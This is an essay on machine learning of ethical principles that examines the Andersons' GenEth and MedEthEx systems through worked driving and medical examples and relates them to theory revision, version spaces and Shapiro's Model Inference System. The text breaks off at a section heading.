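# Theory revision and version-space learning as precursors to the induction of ethical principles by machine

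## From moral verdicts to a rule that predicts them

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems whose choices are ethically acceptable. Designers usually forbid particular behaviours in advance. In a smaller line of work, ethicists judge a handful of concrete dilemmas, and a learning program searches for a general rule that gives the same verdicts. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) described such a program for health care workers whose duties to a patient conflict. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson then built a version for any domain. They presented it in *GenEth*, a conference paper (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), and later in a journal article with the same title (Anderson and Anderson, 2018).

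Learning a rule from examples, and revising it when a new example contradicts it, is a much older problem. Machine learning researchers worked on it from the 1970s to the 1990s, using data such as chemical spectra and students' computer programs, and at least one of them proved that his method would eventually arrive at a correct rule. Whether such results mean anything for ethical principles depends a good deal on how researchers turn moral dilemmas into examples a program can learn from.

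### A dilemma as a list of numbers

The Andersons start from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several "prima facie" duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Anderson and Anderson (2015) point out in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that defenders of this view have never supplied a rule for deciding which duty should win, and say instead that the answer is intuitively obvious in a particular case. The Andersons treat those intuitions as data and try to recover the missing rule from them. They use only cases on which ethicists agree, and think machines should not decide the others.

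GenEth assigns an integer to each ethically relevant feature of an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. The integer is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. Each feature has a corresponding duty to minimise or maximise it, and the duty also gets an integer, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. The duty's integer equals the feature's integer if the duty is to maximise, and is its negative if the duty is to minimise. GenEth represents an action to the learner only as the list of its duty values.

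A case compares two actions. For each duty, the duty differential is the value for the first action minus the value for the second. It measures how much better (positive) or worse (negative) the first action serves that duty than the second.

The Andersons' running example is a car with an automated control that can take over from the driver. Five duties matter, all of them duties to maximise: prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to persons. In Case 1 there is an object ahead, and the driver moves into another lane, which is clear. Should the car take control? With the duties in the order just given, taking control has the values (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) and not taking control has (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). There is no collision either way, and either way the car has left its lane, so the first two entries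 match. Speed and harm don't come into it. What remains is autonomy, which taking control violates and not taking control satisfies. The approved verdict is to leave the driver alone, so the preferable action goes first in the subtraction:

(1, −1, 1, 0, 0) − (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 2, 0, 0)

Swapping the two actions in this positive case gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), which is the same pair in the order the ethicists reject. Negative cases add no new moral information, since each one follows from a verdict already given. But the learner needs them, because with only positive cases it could answer "preferable" to every pair of actions and never make a mistake.

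The full set has six judged cases. The numbers are differentials, with the preferable action first.

| Case | Situation | Preferable action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object ahead; driver moves into a clear lane | Do not take control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Driver drifts in and out of lane, nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
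| 3 | Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Do not take control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | Hay bale ahead, vehicle close behind, no room to change lanes; driver starts to brake | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit with no apparent excuse | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Person ahead, no room to change lanes; driver has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

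The autonomy column holds only 2 or −2, because taking control always reduces the driver's autonomy by the same amount. So the task in this domain is to work out when the other four duties outweigh that loss.

The subtraction also discards the absolute level of each duty. An action that moves the harm duty from −2 to −1 has the same differential as one that moves it from 1 to 2. A rule based only on differentials therefore cannot express an absolute limit such as "never choose an action that violates the duty to prevent harm by 2", however many cases the ethicists supply. This excludes, before any learning begins, the view that some acts are impermissible whatever the alternative.

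### What counts as a rule

The rule that GenEth looks for is a principle: a test p(a₁, a₂) that returns true if action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂. It always has the same shape. Write Δdᵢ for the differential of duty i, and v for a lower bound that the learner has to find. Then p(a₁, a₂) holds if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Each bracket is a clause, and the principle holds when at least one clause holds. A condition is always true if its bound is the lowest value the differential can take, so it is easier to leave it out. "Harm differential at least 1" can therefore be a complete clause. It means that one action is preferable to another if it does more to prevent harm to people.

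The rule needs the "or" because no single clause can cover all six cases without also covering a negative one. A clause that covered all six would need bounds no higher than the lowest entry in each column of the table, (0, 0, −2, −2, 0). But the negative of Case 1, (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), meets all of these bounds, so the clause would make it right to grab the wheel from a driver who has just steered safely round an obstacle.

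The Andersons give two reasons for using clauses instead of a weighted sum of the duties. The first is that linear weights cannot capture how duties interact, which they say their earlier medical work formally proves. Linear weights would be enough for these six driving cases, though. If lane-keeping and harm count double and the other three duties count once, the total is positive in every row (2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2). The argument for clauses therefore depends here on the second reason, which is explanation. Someone who wants to know why the car took over can look up the clause that applied, and then the judged cases from which the program drew it.

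Logicians would write each of these clauses as a Horn clause, an if-then statement with at most one conclusion. A set of clauses is a theory. For example, "A is preferable to B if A prevents more harm to people than B does" and "A is preferable to B if A keeps better to the lane than B does" make up a small theory of good driving. Inductive logic programming is the learning of such theories from examples, and its usual problems have more structure than the driving one. *Inductive Logic Programming*, a survey of the field by Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), gives a family as an example. The learner starts with the information that a grandfather is the father of a parent, that Henry is Jane's father, and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice. It is then told that Henry is grandfather to both children, and from this it can induce the missing clause, that a mother is a parent. The clause about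 grandfathers depends on the clause about parents. In GenEth, every clause draws the same conclusion directly from the numbers, and Anderson and Anderson argue that ethical principles need no more structure than this.

They also prefer inductive logic programming because judged dilemmas are scarce and statistical methods need many examples. Muggleton and De Raedt give this some support, reporting that several systems can learn the sorting algorithm quicksort from as few as six or ten examples. But those systems also get a lot of background knowledge, and GenEth starts with none about its domain, so the quicksort result is weak evidence that six driving cases are enough.

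A rule covers a case when it returns true for it. The clause "harm differential at least 1" covers Cases 3, 4 and 6, where the approved action protects people better, but not Case 1, where nobody is in danger. A rule is consistent if it covers no negative case and complete if it covers every positive case. Used alone as a principle, the harm clause is consistent, because it never selects the action that the ethicists rejected. It is incomplete, because it doesn't cover the cases about drifting out of lane or reckless speeding. The rule "any action is preferable to any other" is complete but inconsistent, because it covers every case, positive or negative.

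To generalise a rule is to change it so that it covers more cases. If the harm clause had begun with a bound of 4, it would have covered only the hay bale, and lowering the bound to 1 would have added the hospital run and the person in the road. Adding a new clause also generalises the principle. To specialise a rule is to change it so that it covers fewer cases. A learner might have to specialise the clause "speed-limit differential at least 1", which prefers the action that keeps the car closer to the limit. The clause correctly covers Case 5, but it also covers the negative of Case 3, (0, 0, −2, 2, −2), so it would stop a driver from speeding to get someone to hospital. Adding a second condition, "and harm differential at least −1", removes the hospital case and keeps Case 5.

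A rule can fit every judged case and still fail on others, as an earlier paper on the same program, Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, shows with a single duty. Suppose the duty's value can be 1, 0 or −1, so that differentials between two actions run from −2 to 2, and the ethicists judge one pair, with a differential of 2. The rule "differential equal to 2" fits that case but fails to cover a pair with a differential of 1. The rule "at least −1" also fits, since it covers 2 and excludes −2, the same pair with its actions reversed, and it gets the new pair right. But it wrongly covers a differential of 0, where neither action is better, and −1, where the first action is worse. Adding ties as negative cases forces the bound up to 1, which corrects both errors. Until somebody supplies such cases, the program cannot detect the problem, which is why the Andersons call its verdicts on untested cases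 provisional.

### Three different jobs

Suppose a program holds the one-condition speeding clause and is then given the hospital case. It might respond in three different ways, each studied in a separate body of work.

A learning program can discard its rule and learn a new one from all the cases. In *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, Sammut describes the standard method as it appears in FOIL, a program Ross Quinlan published in 1990. FOIL finds a set of conditions that some positive examples satisfy and no negative example does, and makes that set one clause of the rule. It then sets aside the examples the clause covers and repeats the process until no positive examples are left. GenEth works roughly this way, and starts again from a blank principle with each new case.

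A program can also keep the rule and repair it. Richards and Mooney (1995), in *Automated Refinement of First-Order Horn-Clause Domain Theories*, define this task as taking an incorrect initial theory and a consistent set of positive and negative examples, and finding a "minimally revised" theory that is correct on those examples. Their system, FORTE, first appeared in Richards and Mooney (1991), in *First-Order Theory Revision*, and was later used to debug students' programs and to revise a model of part of the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System. They note that if the revision didn't have to be minimal, a program could delete every clause and memorise the positive examples. Requiring minimal revision makes sense only if we assume the initial theory was roughly right, which is plausible for a textbook theory of thrusters but more doubtful for a moral principle that a program abstracted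 from two or three cases.

Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System of 1981 falls between these two tasks. It starts with an empty theory, but when the theory implies something false, it revises the theory instead of starting over. According to Sammut, it works back through the faulty proof, checking at each step whether a statement is true, until it reaches a clause that must be false, and it removes that clause. These checks require someone who can answer truthfully, whom the literature calls an oracle. In machine ethics, the ethicists would have to fill that role.

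The last option is to keep every rule that still fits the cases. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, did this for Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Each new example eliminates the candidate rules that conflict with it. In the case of the speeding clause, a program could have raised the speed bound from 1 to 3 instead of adding a condition about harm. That repair also keeps Case 5, which has a differential of 4, and excludes the hospital run, which has a differential of 2. The two repairs agree on all six judged cases but express different moral views, so a program that kept only one of them would adopt a moral view that nobody had chosen. Under the first, speeding justifies taking control unless somebody's safety depends on it. Under the second, only gross speeding justifies taking control, even on the way to hospital. Mild speeding with no excuse would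 presumably have a differential of about 2, so the car would take over under the first rule but not under the second.

In order of date, the main works are these:

| Years | Work | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | Mitchell's version spaces | Keeping every rule that agrees with the examples |
| 1981–1983 | Shapiro's Model Inference System | Tracing an error to a false clause with an oracle's help |
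| 1991–1995 | Richards and Mooney's FORTE | Automatic repair of a roughly correct theory |
| 2006 | Anderson and colleagues' MedEthEx | A decision principle learned from medical dilemmas |
| 2014–2018 | Anderson and Anderson's GenEth | The same for any domain, with features and duties supplied in dialogue with ethicists |

The line of descent is less direct than it looks in the table. The bibliography of the 2014 GenEth paper lists a textbook on inductive logic programming and Quinlan's work on decision trees, but nothing by Mitchell, by Shapiro, or by Richards and Mooney. The Andersons adopted the field's way of learning a rule but made little use of its work on correcting one, which is where most of the guarantees are.

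Anyone planning to use such a learner in a car or a clinic would want to know whether those corrections eventually end in a correct rule that the program then keeps, which learning theorists call identification in the limit. They would also want to know whether, when a verdict about speeding proves one clause wrong, the program fixes that clause without changing the one about people in the road.

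## How GenEth builds a principle and rebuilds it after each new case

When an ethicist enters a case that GenEth's current principle gets wrong, the program goes back to a rule that covers every pair of actions and works out a new principle from all its stored cases. It doesn't look for the clause that caused the error. The procedure is short enough to follow by hand for the driving cases.

### The loop

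If every bound in a clause sits at its minimum, the clause covers everything, including all the negative cases. Anderson and Anderson start there, and the rest of their procedure runs like this:

1. Raise the bounds step by step until the clause covers no negative case.
2. Check the positive cases. If the clause has lost any, set aside those it still covers and add a new clause with all its bounds at the minimum.
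3. Raise the new clause's bounds until it covers no negative case but still covers at least one of the remaining positive cases. Set those aside too.
4. Repeat until no positive cases remain.

The resulting principle is complete and consistent. The loop can fail only when some negative case scores at least as high as some positive case on every duty, because no set of lower bounds can then cover the positive case and exclude the negative one. GenEth checks for the two simplest forms of this problem. It flags a case if the supposedly preferable action does no better than its rival on any duty. If two cases have the same values but opposite verdicts, it prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, name a feature that separates the cases, or widen the scale of an existing feature.

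### From one case to four

The Andersons' trace begins with the driver who steers round an obstacle into a clear lane. At this stage the program has only three features: collision, lane-keeping and autonomy. Their values run from −1 to 1, so the differentials run from −2 to 2, and the starting clause is (−2, −2, −2). The positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Raising the autonomy bound from −2 to −1 excludes the negative case, so learning stops. The resulting principle is "autonomy differential at least −1". Since taking control always has an autonomy differential of −2, this amounts to never taking control.

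Case 2, the driver who drifts in and out of lane, contradicts the principle built from Case 1. GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2) and now has to exclude both (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2). Raising the autonomy bound by one excludes the first, and raising the lane-keeping bound by one excludes the second. But the resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), doesn't cover Case 2, which is (0, 2, −2). GenEth therefore adds another clause and raises its lane-keeping bound to 1, because at 0 the clause would still cover (0, 0, −2), the negative of Case 1.

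Case 3, the hospital run, adds speed and harm, so each clause grows from three bounds to five. The existing principle already gets this case right, but GenEth still generates the most general principle, searches again, and arrives at the same two clauses. The verdict is right for a poor reason, because neither clause depends on speed or harm. The hospital plays no part in the verdict, and the principle would leave alone any speeding driver who stayed in lane.

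Case 4, the hay bale with a vehicle close behind, widens the range of the collision and harm differentials to −4 through 4, and the starting clause is (−4, −2, −2, −2, −4). This time the program needs three clauses.

| Cases learned | Principle | What it gets wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | autonomy ≥ −1 | Leaves the drifting driver alone |
| 1–2 | lane ≥ 1; or lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Nothing |
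| 1–3 | The same | Leaves the driver alone at the hay bale |
| 1–4 | lane ≥ 1; or collision ≥ 1; or lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3 | Leaves the reckless speeder alone |

The harm bound of −3 is the lowest that excludes the negative of Case 4, which has a harm differential of −4, but it is much too lax. In Case 6, where a person is in the road and the driver hasn't braked, leaving the driver alone has a harm differential of −2, which meets the bound. No clause supports taking control in that case, so a car following the four-case principle would let its driver hit the person.

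### The principle from all six cases

With Cases 5 and 6 added, GenEth produced a principle with five clauses:

| Clause | Positive cases it covers |
|---|---|
| lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| collision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| harm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| speed limit ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed limit ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1 | 1 |

Every positive case appears in the table, so the principle is complete. To check consistency, take the negative cases in two groups. In the negatives of Cases 1 and 3 the car takes control wrongly, and the autonomy condition keeps both out of the long last clause. The harm condition keeps the negative of Case 3 out of the speeding clause. In the other four negatives the car wrongly leaves the driver alone. The long clause rejects the drifting driver on lane-keeping, the reckless speeder on speed, and the hay bale and the person in the road on harm. The short clauses cover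 none of the six. (The Andersons' text attributes Case 1 to the fourth clause and Case 5 to the fifth. In the order they print the clauses, it is the other way round.)

The long clause supports leaving the driver alone as long as this is no more than 1 worse on lane-keeping, speed or harm. The short clauses mostly give reasons to take over. This policy seems sensible, but some parts of the principle look worse on inspection.

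The collision clause is redundant, because the harm clause also covers its only case, the hay bale. But the collision clause has no condition about harm, so it also supports preventing a collision by endangering a person. Suppose the car could avoid a parked van by taking control, but only by steering towards a pedestrian. The differentials might be (1, 0, −2, 0, −4). The collision clause covers this pair, and the harm clause covers the same pair with the actions swapped, so the principle ranks each action above the other. At best, this is a tie between denting a van and seriously endangering a pedestrian. None of the six cases sets damage to vehicles against danger to people, so none of them rules out this result.

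The Andersons also write that a principle can define a transitive relation, which a robot could use to sort its available actions from best to worst. This principle isn't transitive. Take three actions that differ only in their values for lane-keeping and harm: A is (0, −2), B is (−1, 2) and C is (0, 2). The principle prefers A to B because A keeps better to the lane. It also prefers B to C, because the long clause allows a loss of 1 on lane-keeping. Yet it doesn't prefer A to C, since A is far more dangerous and no better at lane-keeping. This doesn't matter for a dilemma with two options, but a robot sorting a longer list could get a different answer depending on which pairs it compared.

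The long clause requires a speed differential of at least −1, which is a higher bound than the procedure needs. A bound of −3 would still exclude the reckless speeder, at −4, and every other negative case. The principle is therefore slightly less general than the "most general specification" that the Andersons say their procedure aims for. Their step-by-step trace stops at Case 4, so it doesn't show where the −1 came from.

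### Starting again instead of repairing

Case 3 shows most clearly that GenEth re-induces its principle instead of revising it. The old principle was right about the new case, so a theory revision program would have left it alone, but GenEth started over anyway. In the Andersons' trace, the step "The most general principle is generated" appears for all four cases. Their earlier *GENETH* paper also returns to the most general principle as cases come in, using the example of a robot that reminds patients to take their medication. The old principle has no influence on the new one, except that both have to fit the same earlier cases.

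Rebuilding the principle after each new case has several advantages when there are so few cases. "Never take control" was not even roughly right, and the program arrived at it only because of which case the ethicists entered first, so there was no reason to keep later principles close to it. Relearning also prevents a new case from changing the verdict on an old one, because the program keeps every earlier case and must fit them all. The computation is trivial, since six judged cases give only twelve lists of five numbers.

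Rebuilding the principle makes extra work for anyone who has already read and approved it. Suppose a hospital's ethics board has approved a principle clause by clause, and then a new case arrives about a situation that only one clause covers. The program may return the other clauses unchanged, as it did after Case 3, but no step in the procedure favours that outcome. The board would have to compare the two versions itself.

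GenEth does revise its set of features and scales. The medication robot began with a single duty, to minimise harm, and acquired others as the ethicist met cases that the existing duties couldn't tell apart. After each change, GenEth learned the principle again from the start.

### MedEthEx and the argument against weights

The medical program that preceded GenEth had a fixed set of duties. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gives the fullest account of its training. In the dilemma used for training, a competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and a health care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy.

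Trying again may prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and may improve the patient's life not at all, somewhat or a lot. The refusal may be fully autonomous, or it may not be, for example because the patient is misinformed or depressed. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, of which the team used four for training. The differentials again put the preferable action first.

| What the patient refuses | Preferable action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
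|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Relief from the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

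From these and their negatives MedEthEx learned four clauses:

- autonomy ≥ 3
- nonmaleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

In plain terms, the worker should challenge a decision only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or the loss of a large benefit. The four clauses cover all 18 cases, which Anderson and colleagues take as support for their approach. The support is modest, because the clause "autonomy ≥ 3" alone settles the nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous. With so few possible cases, an ethicist could also have written out all the verdicts quickly. The useful result is the short statement of what the verdicts have in common, which the team says no one had given for this theory of medical ethics.

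MedEthEx is also where the argument against weighted sums has real force. Anderson and colleagues refer to a conference paper of 2005 for that argument, but their four training cases are enough to prove it. Add up two copies of the antibiotic case, two of the virus case, four of the chemotherapy case and one of the surgery case:

2(−4, −4, 3) + 2(0, −2, 2) + 4(2, 2, −2) + (0, 4, −2) = (0, 0, 0)

Any weights that gave each of these cases a positive score would also give their sum a positive score. But the sum is zero on every duty, so its score is zero under any weights. Therefore, no weighted sum can reproduce the four verdicts, even with negative weights.

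However, the proof depends on the numbers the team chose for autonomy. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 2, and accepting a less autonomous one scores 1. The gap in the verdicts is much larger, since a fully autonomous refusal prevails over everything else, including the patient's death. If full autonomy scored 8, its differential would be 9, and weights of 4 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. So linear weights fail partly because of the ethics and partly because the scale puts "fully autonomous" one step above "not quite".

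Clauses still have an advantage over a weighted sum because they only test whether a differential reaches a bound. If someone stretches the scale of differentials, the bound moves with it and the verdicts stay the same. A weighted sum works only if someone finds the right size for every step on every scale, and ethicists who agree that one refusal is more autonomous than another may have no view on whether it is twice or eight times as autonomous.

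GenEth later recovered almost the same principle as MedEthEx without being given the duties in advance. In the medication-reminder example, the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses a dose. After three cases, the principle was "harm ≥ 1; or benefit ≥ 3; or harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1". These clauses have the same bounds as the last three in MedEthEx's principle. The remaining MedEthEx clause, "autonomy ≥ 3", is missing because the reminder cases don't distinguish fully autonomous refusals from others. The result is a reasonable check that the dialogue with the ethicist works, but a weaker test of the ethics, because the same team supplied the cases and already knew what principle to expect.

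The 2006 article describes error handling differently. Anderson and colleagues write that if a negative case turns up in the region a clause covers, the training module "will modify the clause to account for it". This sounds like repair, but they don't say how the program would choose the modification. By the time the Andersons published a full trace, for GenEth, the program was starting over with each new case.

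### What the Ethical Turing Test measured

To test GenEth's principles, the Andersons compared the system's answers with those of ethicists in what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for judging whether a machine can think. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and 123 of their 140 answers, about 88 per cent, matched the system's. On every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system.

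One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times, so they agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent. Each GenEth dilemma offers two actions, so random answers would have matched the system's about half the time.

About 60 per cent of the questions came from GenEth's training cases. The procedure guarantees that the principle returns the verdicts it was given on those cases, so an outside ethicist who disagrees with the system there is really disagreeing with the person who supplied the verdict. These questions are still useful, because the method depends on using only cases on which ethicists agree, and the results suggest that they mostly did. But the questions don't measure how well the program generalises. A lookup table of the training cases would have scored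 the same on them, and in the driving domain so would the weighted sum that fits all six cases.

Only the new questions test the learning, but the 88 per cent figure combines them with the rest. The driving domain had only two new questions. One repeated the hay bale case without mentioning a vehicle behind. The other, about a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit, is hard for this principle to settle. If mild speeding has a speed differential of 2, the speeding clause makes the car take over. Leaving the driver alone fails the long clause, but only because of the unexplained bound of −1. With a bound of −3, which also fits all six cases, both actions would satisfy the principle.

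Someone has to turn each question into numbers before the system can answer it, whereas the ethicists read a description in English. A mismatch might therefore come from the principle or from the numbers. The Andersons suggest that rewording the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved" would improve the score. It probably would, but the new wording would also point the ethicists to the features the program uses, and noticing which features matter is much of what makes a real dilemma hard.

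Disagreement was greatest over the patient who refuses treatment, the MedEthEx dilemma. For their medical cases, Anderson and colleagues had relied on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on their own ethicist, "whose views reflect a general consensus". They had also chosen medicine partly because they thought its ethicists agreed more than those in other applied fields. The Andersons reply that an autonomous system is less likely to operate in this domain because it is ethically sensitive, and that agreement was clearer in the other three. That is a fair reply, but it still leaves the best-studied principle in this line of work with the weakest support from outside ethicists.

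The Andersons had earlier favoured a comparative test, which Brown (2012) describes in a summary of an article they published in 2007. An evaluator looks at pairs of decisions, one by a human and one by a machine, and the machine passes if the evaluator doesn't pick it as the less moral of the two significantly more often than the human. A machine could do better than people on that test, whereas in the Ethical Turing Test it can at most agree with the ethicists, whose answers are the standard.

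### Where the method came from

GenEth closely resembles the older work on learning and revising rules, but the reference lists don't show that it drew on that work directly. In the 2006 article and the earlier *GENETH* paper, the only general work on machine learning cited is *Inductive Logic Programming: Techniques and Applications*, a textbook by Nada Lavrač and Sašo Džeroski. The 2014 paper has a longer list, but it also omits the work on revising rules. If ideas from that work reached the Andersons, they presumably came through the textbook.

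Anderson and colleagues credit the idea of revising principles to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethicists move back and forth between principles and judgements about particular cases, adjusting as they go. The Andersons credit the changing stock of features to a 2006 essay by Alan Bundy and Fiona McNeill, which treats a program's representation of the world as something that can change. They compare GenEth with decision trees, which they say gave a less readable rule that covered fewer new cases, and with support vector machines, which can hardly explain their answers. Both methods also learn from examples without starting from an earlier rule, and the Andersons never compare GenEth with a program that repairs one.

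Some of GenEth's steps are still the same in substance as those of earlier systems. Raising one bound by one step makes a clause slightly more specific, and Shapiro's system also searched through such small specialisations, using what he called a refinement operator. Like half of Mitchell's method, GenEth starts with a rule that covers everything and uses negative cases to narrow it. It builds the principle in a clause-by-clause loop, as FOIL does. GenEth also prompts its ethicists for particular kinds of case, such as one with the opposite verdict to an existing case or one that involves a duty missing from the principle. Shapiro's program also queried its oracle, but used the answers to locate an error.

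GenEth discards every clause of the old principle, so it has no counterpart to that search for the error. It also lacks FORTE's preference for small changes and Mitchell's record of the other rules that would have fitted. The ethicists learn that their new case has produced a new principle, but not which part of the old one was wrong.

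## Finding the clause that is to blame

The Model Inference System uses a contradicting case to find the false clause in its theory, and discards only that clause. *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (Shapiro, 1981) bases the method on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as a series of conjectures and refutations, and reports a proof that the method eventually settles on a correct theory for certain families of problems. The method needs someone to answer questions about the steps between the facts of a case and the verdict. Programmers can often do this for their own programs, but ethicists may find it harder than judging the case itself.

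### Deleting clauses and refining them

The system reads facts one at a time, each labelled true or false, and keeps a theory that agrees with all of them so far. Kawasaki, Shinohara and Arikawa (1990), in *Model Inference Using Bidirectional Refinements*, explain that it begins with a contradiction, a single clause with neither conditions nor conclusion, from which every statement follows. Like GenEth's starting clause, this covers everything. After each new fact the system makes two kinds of correction until the theory fits again:

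- If the theory proves something false, trace the proof back to a false clause and delete it.
- If the theory fails to prove something true, add more specific versions of clauses deleted earlier.

A refinement operator supplies the more specific versions. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng, in *Subsumption and Refinement in Model Inference*, define a refinement of a clause as a clause that the original logically implies and that is larger on some measure of size. For any clause, the operator lists a set of such refinements. From "disclosure is permitted" it might list "disclosure is permitted if the patient consented" and "disclosure is permitted if a court ordered it", each of which covers fewer cases than the original. The size measure must allow only finitely many clauses of each size, so that a search through the clauses below a given size always ends.

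If the operator can't reach every clause, the system may delete a false clause and never find the right replacement. Shapiro claimed that one of his operators could reach every clause that has no redundant conditions. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng proved him wrong. One of their counterexamples, put in everyday terms, starts from "a person qualifies if that person trusts Ann". Suppose the correct clause also requires that some two people, y and z, trust each other. The operator would have to add "y trusts z" and "z trusts y" one at a time. But the first addition would only require that somebody trusts somebody, which is redundant because the person already trusts Ann. The operator doesn't add redundant conditions, so it can't get from there to the correct clause. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng also found a clause that the operator can't reach from any starting point, and they designed an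 operator without these gaps. GenEth's simpler clauses don't have the problem, because raising one bound at a time leads from the minimum to any list of bounds.

### Tracing a wrong verdict

Suppose a theory about passing on medical records has two clauses:

- **Disclosure clause:** disclosure is permitted if the patient consented.
- **Consent clause:** the patient consented if the patient signed the form.

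A patient signs because her employer has threatened to dismiss her. The theory proves that disclosure is permitted, since she signed and therefore consented. The ethicists say it is not permitted. At least one clause must be false, but the verdict alone doesn't show which.

So the program queries the ethicists on whether the patient consented. If they say no, the consent clause is false, because she signed without consenting. If they say yes, the disclosure clause is false, because disclosure is still not permitted even though she consented. An ethicist could reasonably say yes, arguing that she knowingly chose to sign and that the threat makes her consent invalid rather than absent.

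Maeji and Kanamori (1988), in *Top-down Zooming Diagnosis of Logic Programs*, call this kind of failure a wrong clause instance, meaning a particular application of a clause with true premises and a false conclusion. One such instance refutes the clause, because the clause is meant to hold for every patient.

If the answer was no, the system deletes the consent clause. The theory is now too weak, because it can't prove that anyone consented, even patients who signed freely. The system then tries refinements of the deleted clause. "The patient consented if the patient signed the form and acted freely" restores the right verdicts. Replacing "acted freely" with "is an adult" doesn't restore them if the threatened patient is an adult.

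Which clause the program revises can also affect other decisions. Suppose the theory has a third clause, that surgery is permitted if the patient consented. Repairing the consent clause corrects the verdicts on surgery as well. If the program changes the disclosure clause instead, the theory will still permit surgery on a patient who signed under threat, until someone supplies such a case.

### Why the trace ends at a false clause

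The proof forms a tree, with the verdict at the root and each conclusion joined to the premises beneath it. The root is false, so if all the premises directly beneath it are true, the clause that joins them to it is false and the search is over. Otherwise the program moves down to a false premise and repeats the test. The tree is finite, so the search must end, at the latest when it reaches a statement with no premises. A false statement of this kind is itself the error, because the theory asserts it without conditions. In the consent example, this would happen if somebody had forged the signature, and the fault would then lie in the record of the case.

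*A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) proves the general result, by induction on the size of the tree, that any tree containing a false statement contains a false statement whose premises are all true. It illustrates the search with a faulty sorting program that returns the list 2, 1 unchanged. The program should split the numbers after the first into those up to 2 and those above 2, but it puts 1 in the upper group. The debugger asks whether that split is right, and the programmer says no. It then asks whether splitting an empty list should give two empty lists, and the programmer says yes. These two answers identify the faulty clause, which puts a number in the upper group without checking that it is larger than 2.

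The search finds one false clause but may miss others, because it ignores everything beneath a true conclusion, and a true conclusion can come from a false clause. Francel and Rugaber (2013), in *Fault Localization Using Execution Traces*, give the example of a program that multiplies two numbers instead of adding them, yet gets the right answer for 2 and 2. Similarly, if a patient signed under threat but had freely agreed by telephone the day before, "she consented" is true, so the search misses the false consent clause.

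When the theory fails to derive a correct verdict, there is no proof to trace. Suppose a patient who cannot write agrees aloud in front of two witnesses. The ethicists say that disclosure is permitted, but the theory can't prove it. The program can still ask whether the patient consented. If she did, the theory lacks a clause about consent. Otherwise, it lacks one about disclosure. Maeji and Kanamori call a true statement an uncovered atom if no clause derives it from true premises. They prove that any incorrect program that always finishes running has at least one wrong clause instance or uncovered atom.

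Questions about missing answers can be harder for the oracle to answer. *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis* (2023) describes showing the oracle a query with all the answers the program found and asking whether any are missing. For consent, the oracle might have to read a list of every patient who consented according to the theory and notice who isn't on it. The diagnosis is also less precise, because it identifies a concept with an incomplete definition rather than a particular false clause.

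The Model Inference System can fill such a gap only because it once held the unconditional clause "the patient consented" and deleted it. It can therefore try "the patient consented if the patient agreed before witnesses" as another refinement of that clause. An ethics board that wrote its two clauses by hand would have no store of deleted clauses. Kawasaki and colleagues point out that when a learner starts from a theory roughly similar to a correct one, it isn't known whether the theory should be made more specific or more general, and moving in a single direction may never produce a correct one, so their method allows both.

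### How many questions it takes

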